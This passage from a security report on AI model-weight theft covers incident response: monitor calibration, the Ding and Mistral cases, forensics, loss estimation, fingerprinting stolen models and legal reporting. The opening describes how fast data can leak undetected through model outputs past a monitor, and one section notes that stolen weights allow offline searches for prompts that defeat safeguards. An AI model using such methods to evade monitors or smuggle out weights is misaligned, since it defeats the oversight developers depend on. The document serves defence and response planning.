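Running 10,000 monitors, each with up to a 1% chance of a false alarm, could produce as many as 100 false alarms. The operator can bring the total risk of a false alarm back to 1% by raising the alarm level from 200 to 2 million, provided one calibration is valid for all the servers. In the illustration above, an alarm would then require seven events in a row instead of four, so the extra protection adds little delay.

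Even the leaks that the monitor missed are slow. The fastest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that sends 1 TB of text a day would need almost three years to leak a 1 TB model, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. This estimate assumes four bytes per token and an intruder on every server.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates don't protect small secrets. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same undetected rate would take about 30 responses. Even the intruder without the seed could send an estimated 470 bits from that model before the median alarm, if the operator replayed every response. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in a few hours, so an intruder may well find one.

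An operator could hold back each response until it passes the replay, but that would mean checking all traffic and making users wait. Keeping the keys to weight backups off the inference servers, and off any machine those servers can reach, is cheaper and more reliable.

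## Responding to a suspected theft of model weights

A response team that suspects a theft of model weights has to stop further losses while it is still working out what was taken. Two precedents are useful, though neither was a break-in at an AI cluster. A Google engineer copied the designs of the company's AI infrastructure, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model made by the French company.

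### How Google found Linwei Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the GPUs in its supercomputing data centers, which gave him access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied them to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (February 2025). The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that assigns work to them.

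Google already logged its employees' file transfers, and both software and analysts checked the logs for suspicious activity. Ding pasted the contents of source files into a notes application and uploaded them as new PDFs, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. The amount of data was also small. Prosecutors presented evidence at his trial that he had taken more than 2,000 pages, which even at 1 MB a page is about 2 GB, or 0.1% of a 2 TB checkpoint.

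On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of Google's information. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 587 days before.

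Searching Ding's full network history when he was interviewed on 8 December, instead of three weeks later, might have exposed the earlier uploads before he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded them less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the statement. As with the port-sweep alert at OpenAI, the inquiry seems to have ended too soon because investigators accepted an innocent explanation for one event.

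### The records that proved the copying

Google's network history showed when Ding had uploaded files. The FBI found proof of what he had taken when it searched his personal account with a warrant on 13 January 2024 and found more than 500 confidential files. It had carried out an earlier search on 6 January, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. Camera footage from the entrance to his building showed another employee scanning Ding's badge while Ding was in China, so the door records alone would have been misleading.

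Google could reconstruct the uploads because it had kept more than 19 months of network history. If it had kept only a year, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of uploads. One of the four original charges concerned files that Ding allegedly took around 1 June 2022, during those months.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned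 his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Logs and recovered files were good evidence of copying but much weaker evidence of whom he meant to help.

### The Mistral model on Hugging Face

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on the forum 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users noticed the model performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision.

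Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral's logs would not normally record what happened on a customer's machines, so the company may have been unable to detect the copying. If each customer's copy carried a different watermark, Mistral could have used it to identify the source, but Mensch did not explain how the company had traced the leak.

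Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Removal would have achieved little, because another user had already published an unquantized version made from the leaked one.

### Why a theft of weights can't be undone

Developers can't disable stolen weights the way they can disable a stolen password, by changing it. The thief can run the model for as long as it is worth running, and can make further copies, even if the developer takes the model out of service.

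The theft also makes the model that the developer still serves easier to attack. Someone who has the weights can use the model's internal calculations to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, without sending any requests that the developer could see. Prompts that work on the stolen copy should also work on the original unless additional filters stop them.

A response can achieve the most before the thief has a complete, usable copy. Stopping a transfer after 30% of the weights have left is a success, because a model missing most of its weights generally doesn't work. Keeping the decryption key from a thief who has only encrypted files is equally valuable. After a complete theft, responders try to find the copy, warn people who might be harmed and replace the model sooner than planned.

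### What NIST's guidance covers

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a rewrite of SP 800-61, NIST's standard guide to responding to incidents. The 2012 version gave detailed instructions. The new one leaves them out because they change too often and vary too much between organizations, and it suggests that each organization write playbooks, which list concrete steps for particular kinds of incident.

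An operator can base the structure of its weight theft playbook on NIST guidance, but has to fill in the details for its own cluster. The table lists the steps in a sensible order, though several have to run at the same time.

| Step | How established it is |
|---|---|
| Declare the incident | Standard practice, but operators have to write their own criteria for weights |
| Cut outbound paths | Standard practice; Bath did it in 2020 and OpenAI in 2026 |
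| Capture memory and containers | Standard on ordinary servers, much less so on GPUs |
| Revoke accounts and keys | Standard practice |
| Decide whether to halt training | Little public precedent; OpenAI halted a model's training in July 2026, but not over stolen weights |
| Identify exposed checkpoints and keys | Log analysis is standard, but a complete inventory of checkpoints may not exist |
| Estimate the loss | Standard for ordinary files, harder for weights because a thief can compress them |
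| Search for the stolen model | Mostly research methods |
| Notify authorities and others | Legal and contractual duties, some of them new |

### Who declares an incident, and on what evidence

NIST's definition of an incident includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information, so a team can declare one without proof that weights have left the cluster. To decide whether to declare an incident, Nelson and colleagues recommend applying written criteria to what analysts know and what they have to assume, and accounting for known causes of false alarms.

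For weights, an operator could decide that any one of these is enough:

- an intruder has controlled an account or machine that can read the weights, even if nobody has found a transfer;
- someone opened a whole checkpoint, and the owner of the account denies doing so;
- a machine that can read the weights has sent more than a set amount of data to an unapproved address, and nobody can explain it;
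- an outsider reports that the model is for sale or online.

These criteria are examples and would need testing against a site's normal activity. The last one depends on outsiders knowing whom to contact. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organizations provide a channel for reports from outsiders and take them seriously.

The person who declares the incident should be on duty when the alert arrives. NIST's guide says an organization's policy should specify who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that leaders may reserve high-impact decisions for themselves, such as shutting down a critical service. An AI developer could let the on-call incident lead declare an incident and cut outbound traffic immediately, while an executive decides whether to stop a public service or a training run. The policy also needs a rule for when the executive doesn't answer, such as letting the lead decide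 after 15 minutes.

### Cutting the outbound paths

The first step is to block outbound traffic from every machine that can read the weights. This is usually better than switching the machines off, which would erase the evidence in their memory. On a training cluster, the operator can usually block every outbound link except those that responders use and the one that carries telemetry to the SOC.

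Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so responders also have to end the ones already open and then check on a separate device, such as the border router, that the traffic has stopped. They also have to suspend the exemptions that allow approved transfers of the weights between data centers.

Access to weights in cloud object storage needs to be blocked separately, because anyone with a valid credential may be able to download them from the cloud provider without going through the cluster. The operator can restrict the storage to requests from known networks, and can prepare that change before an incident. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering whether to authorize providers to act automatically against some kinds of attack.

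A cluster that serves the public is harder to disconnect. If the operator has a second cluster that the intruder has not reached, it can send users there and isolate the first. Otherwise, the operator must choose between an outage and leaving open a connection that the intruder may still be using.

Responders sometimes let an intruder continue in order to learn more. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting an attacker to an isolated environment for this purpose, but advise consulting lawyers first and warn that the delay can be dangerous. At 1 Gbit/s, an intruder can copy 450 GB of weights an hour, more than a fifth of a 2 TB checkpoint. A team that wants to watch should therefore block the outbound traffic first and accept that the intruder may notice.

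### Capturing memory and containers before rebuilding

The most useful evidence on a compromised node is often in its memory, which holds running programs, open connections and sometimes the intruder's keys. A restart erases this evidence, and on a node without a disk, where the operating system also runs from memory, it erases nearly everything.

A GPU node may have 2 TB of main memory, which takes about 33 minutes to copy at 1 GB per second. Responders facing hundreds of suspect nodes might therefore copy memory only from the node that opened the weight shards and the one that sent the data, and save lists of processes, network connections and logged-in users from the rest.

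Containers disappear even sooner. When Kubernetes deletes a pod, the files written inside its containers normally go with it. Kubernetes also keeps its record of recent events, such as which pods started where, for only an hour by default. Responders therefore have to stop automatic cleanup, including any that deletes idle cloud machines. Draining a node can also destroy evidence. In Kubernetes, it removes the node's pods and much of the evidence with them, whereas in Slurm the node finishes its current job and accepts no new ones, though a cleanup script may still delete temporary files when that job ends. To preserve a pod, an administrator can "cordon" its Kubernetes node, which blocks new work but leaves running pods alone.

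Kubernetes can also save a running container's state to a file so that investigators can examine it elsewhere, but this may not work for a program that is using GPUs. Nvidia provides a tool that suspends a program and copies its GPU memory into main memory. It was built for saving and resuming jobs, so investigators should test it on their own systems before they need it. GPU memory would rarely identify an intruder, but it can help establish which model a program had loaded, or that a supposedly idle GPU was compressing weights.

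Copies of a model server's memory contain the weights and possibly the key that decrypts them, so the evidence store needs the same protection as the checkpoint store. Nelson and colleagues advise limiting access to incident records and preserving their integrity and origin. Responders compute a checksum as soon as they make each copy, and record who handled it and when. This takes little effort and matters if the case reaches court, as Ding's did.

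### Revoking accounts and keys

Once responders have saved the list of active sessions, they can lock the intruder out. Disabling one account at a time warns the intruder, who may then switch to another, so it is better to list all the compromised accounts first and disable them at once.

Changing a password usually isn't enough, because open sessions may continue and temporary cloud credentials may work until they expire. Responders have to end the sessions and cancel the credentials separately. They also have to replace every secret that the compromised accounts could read, including keys in scripts and on shared storage, even if the logs don't show that anyone read them.

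Disabling a compromised service account may crash a training job that uses it to save checkpoints. The operator can first create a new account, let the job save once more, and restart it under the new account. If the intruder can read the checkpoint store, the last save should go somewhere else.

When the suspect is an employee, their manager and colleagues may unknowingly warn them. Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. The Ding case suggests suspending access to sensitive files while the employee's explanation is still being checked.

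### Deciding whether to halt training

Stopping a large training run is expensive. The most expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud in 2024 cost about $98 an hour, so leaving 1,000 of them idle for a day would cost about $2.4 million. Killing the job also discards the work done since its last checkpoint, an average of half an hour if the job saves hourly.

A one-hour pause costs $98,000, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If pausing would prevent the theft of a model that expensive, it is worthwhile even if the probability of theft is only about 0.13%. But this reasoning would also justify pausing for many false alarms, and it applies only if the pause itself prevents the theft, which blocking outbound traffic usually does at much lower cost.

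Halting training is justified when the intruder controls nodes in the training job or when the exfiltration path can't be blocked without stopping the job. It is also justified if the intruder could have changed the training code or the weights, since further training would build on a model that the developer can't trust. Otherwise, training can generally continue once the path is blocked, with new checkpoints saved to storage that the intruder has never been able to reach.

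Before resuming from an old checkpoint, the operator should compare it with a checksum that a separate system recorded when the job saved it. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. They add that after a highly sophisticated intrusion whose full extent is unknown, an organization may have to replace the hardware itself. That would be very expensive for a cluster with thousands of GPU nodes, so most operators would probably reinstall the firmware, each device's built-in software, and monitor the machines more closely.

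### Which checkpoints could the intruder read?

The storage and scheduler logs show which shards an account opened, if the operator had enabled that logging. Without those records, investigators have to assume that the intruder could have read everything the account had permission to read at the time. If the intruder had root on a node, they also have to assume that the intruder could have read every checkpoint on the storage that the node mounted.

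The list has to include copies of the model, which may exist as a training checkpoint, a compressed version for serving, a backup in another region and an old test copy that nobody has deleted. In July 2026, OpenAI took six days to find the last checkpoint it wanted to shut down.

Encryption doesn't protect weights from an intruder using an authorized account if the storage system decrypts files automatically for that account. If the files were still encrypted when they were taken, investigators need to find out whether the thief also got the key. The key management service's log records which account requested decryption and when. A request from an unfamiliar machine during the intrusion would be strong evidence that the key was exposed.

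Replacing the encryption key after a theft protects only the files that the operator re-encrypts. The old key still decrypts the stolen files, so once the operator has re-encrypted its own data, it also has to destroy every copy of the old key it holds. Destroying these copies does not help if the thief already has the key.

### A worked example: 300 GB, 60 days of records, 90 days of access

Suppose investigators find that an intruder first got in 90 days ago through an account that could read a 2 TB checkpoint, stored as 512 shards and containing one trillion weights at two bytes each. Flow records go back 60 days and show 300 GB of unexplained outbound traffic.

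The 300 GB of unexplained data equals 15% of the 2 TB of weights, so if the thief didn't compress the weights, at most 15% of them left during those 60 days. The true figure could be zero, because the data may have been something else. There are no flow records for the first 30 days, so they give no upper limit for that period.

| Period | Unexplained outbound data | Possible loss, uncompressed | Possible loss, compressed |
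|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 60 days ago | Unknown | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Last 60 days | 300 GB | 0–15% | Up to 100%, at 2.4 bits per weight or fewer |

The last column follows from dividing 300 GB, or 2.4 trillion bits, by a trillion weights, which gives 2.4 bits per weight. A common form of quantization uses four bits per weight and would need 500 GB. Fitting the model into 300 GB would take heavier compression, which tends to make a model's answers worse. But Brown and colleagues achieved enough compression that investigators can't rule out a complete but degraded copy.

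The 15% figure also depends on how much of the 2 TB is weights. A checkpoint for resuming training often includes the optimizer state, extra data that the training program needs but a thief can leave behind. If only 300 GB were weights, the same flow records would be consistent with a complete theft.

Two further conditions must hold. First, the flow records must cover every route out. They would miss a direct download from cloud storage or a drive carried out of the building. Second, the investigators must have explained the traffic correctly. If a thief sent data to an approved backup provider, that traffic would have been counted as explained.

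Storage logs can tighten the estimate for the last 60 days. Three hundred gigabytes is about 77 shards. If the logs are complete and the intruder opened only 77 shards in the whole 90 days, then the intruder took at most 15% of the weights, even if the data was compressed. If the intruder opened all 512, the 300 GB may be a compressed copy of the whole model, or the remaining 1.7 TB may still be somewhere inside the cluster. Compressing a trillion weights takes a lot of processing, so scheduler records or an agent on the node might show it.

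Other evidence can narrow the first 30 days:

- If the training job created the checkpoint 45 days ago, it did not exist during the first 30 days of the intrusion. An earlier checkpoint of the same model might have, though, and could be nearly as valuable.
- A bandwidth cap limits what could have left. Sending 2 TB in 30 days takes an average of 6.2 Mbit/s, so a cap below that rules out a complete uncompressed copy. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would allow 3.2 TB.
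- Monthly router totals may still exist for that period. If the cluster normally sends 30 TB a month and the total varies by 10%, an extra 2 TB would not stand out. If it normally sends 500 GB, the theft would be obvious.

If none of this evidence exists, the operator should plan as though the thief has the whole model, since wrongly assuming the opposite would do much more harm. This assumption doesn't establish that a theft occurred. An honest public statement would include the 300 GB and the 60 days, and disclose that the company has no network records for the previous month. "We have no evidence that weights were stolen" would be true, but it would hide that nobody could have found such evidence for a third of the intrusion.

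Nelson and colleagues call estimating the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of the response. They recommend searching other likely targets as well as the machines known to be affected, because a superficial search can leave an intruder active elsewhere. In this example, responders would check every other account that could read the weights. The 90 days is also an estimate, and finding an earlier login would lengthen the period without records.

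### Searching for the stolen model

If the thief publishes the model, the developer can compare its weights directly with the originals. Quantizing the model, as in the Mistral leak, changes the files' checksums but keeps the weights close to their original values. Models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights, so a close match across billions of numbers is practically conclusive. Mistral's leaked model, however, started from Meta's Llama 2, so it might resemble other models derived from Llama 2. In such cases, the comparison should look at how each model differs from the shared ancestor.

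If the thief offers the model only as an online service, the developer can see its answers but not its weights. One proposed way to identify a stolen model from its answers is to train it, before release, to give unusual answers to secret prompts. Suppose a developer plants 20 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each. Further training by the thief may erase some of the planted answers, so the developer flags any service that gives five or more of them. If the answers are independent, an unrelated model would give at least five about once in 730,000 tests. Testing 10,000 innocent services would then have about a 1.4% chance of flagging at least one.

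The 1% figure is the weak point in this calculation, and the developer would have to measure it on many other models. A rival might also learn some of the planted answers by training on the developer's published answers, without stealing any weights. A match on secret prompts therefore justifies a legal demand for the files so that they can be compared directly, which would give much stronger evidence.

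Failing to find a copy of the model is weak evidence that nobody took it. A state agency or a competitor could run stolen weights privately for years, and the developer cannot test a model it cannot query. In the Mistral case, outsiders recognized the model quickly because the leaker had posted it publicly.

### Whom to notify, and how soon

Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who has to be told, by whom and when. For a weight theft, the list would include the cloud provider that hosts the cluster, any partner that holds a copy of the weights and the police. Early contact with law enforcement helps because investigators with a warrant can obtain records that the victim can't, such as the contents of a suspect's private account. In Ding's case, the FBI's first search came eight days after Google discovered the earlier uploads and one day before the date of his flight.

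Legal duties differ over whether theft alone is enough.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Does theft alone trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Very probably |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No, the theft has to result in death or bodily injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |

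The EU's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose models, which can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up its safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a deadline of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline applies even if nobody was hurt, and the theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly count as serious. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may choose other ways to comply, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

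Five days is too short to complete the analysis in the worked example. The operator's first report would have to give the range of possible losses, from nothing to the whole model, and later reports could narrow it.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the exfiltration of weights as such an incident, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Mayer Brown, 2025). A 24-hour deadline applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't extend the duty to a theft that causes no death or injury.

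New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The bill legislators passed in 2025 counted a theft of weights as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's, so theft alone probably does not require a report. Developers should check the final definition before a theft occurs.

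California requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to injury. A report would be most useful immediately after the theft, when the authorities could still warn others or help to find the copy. By the time someone uses the model to injure people, months may have passed and the thief may have made more copies. Developers can choose to report earlier, and their incident plans should make that the default for any suspected theft of weights, because staff in the middle of a response have many reasons to put it off.
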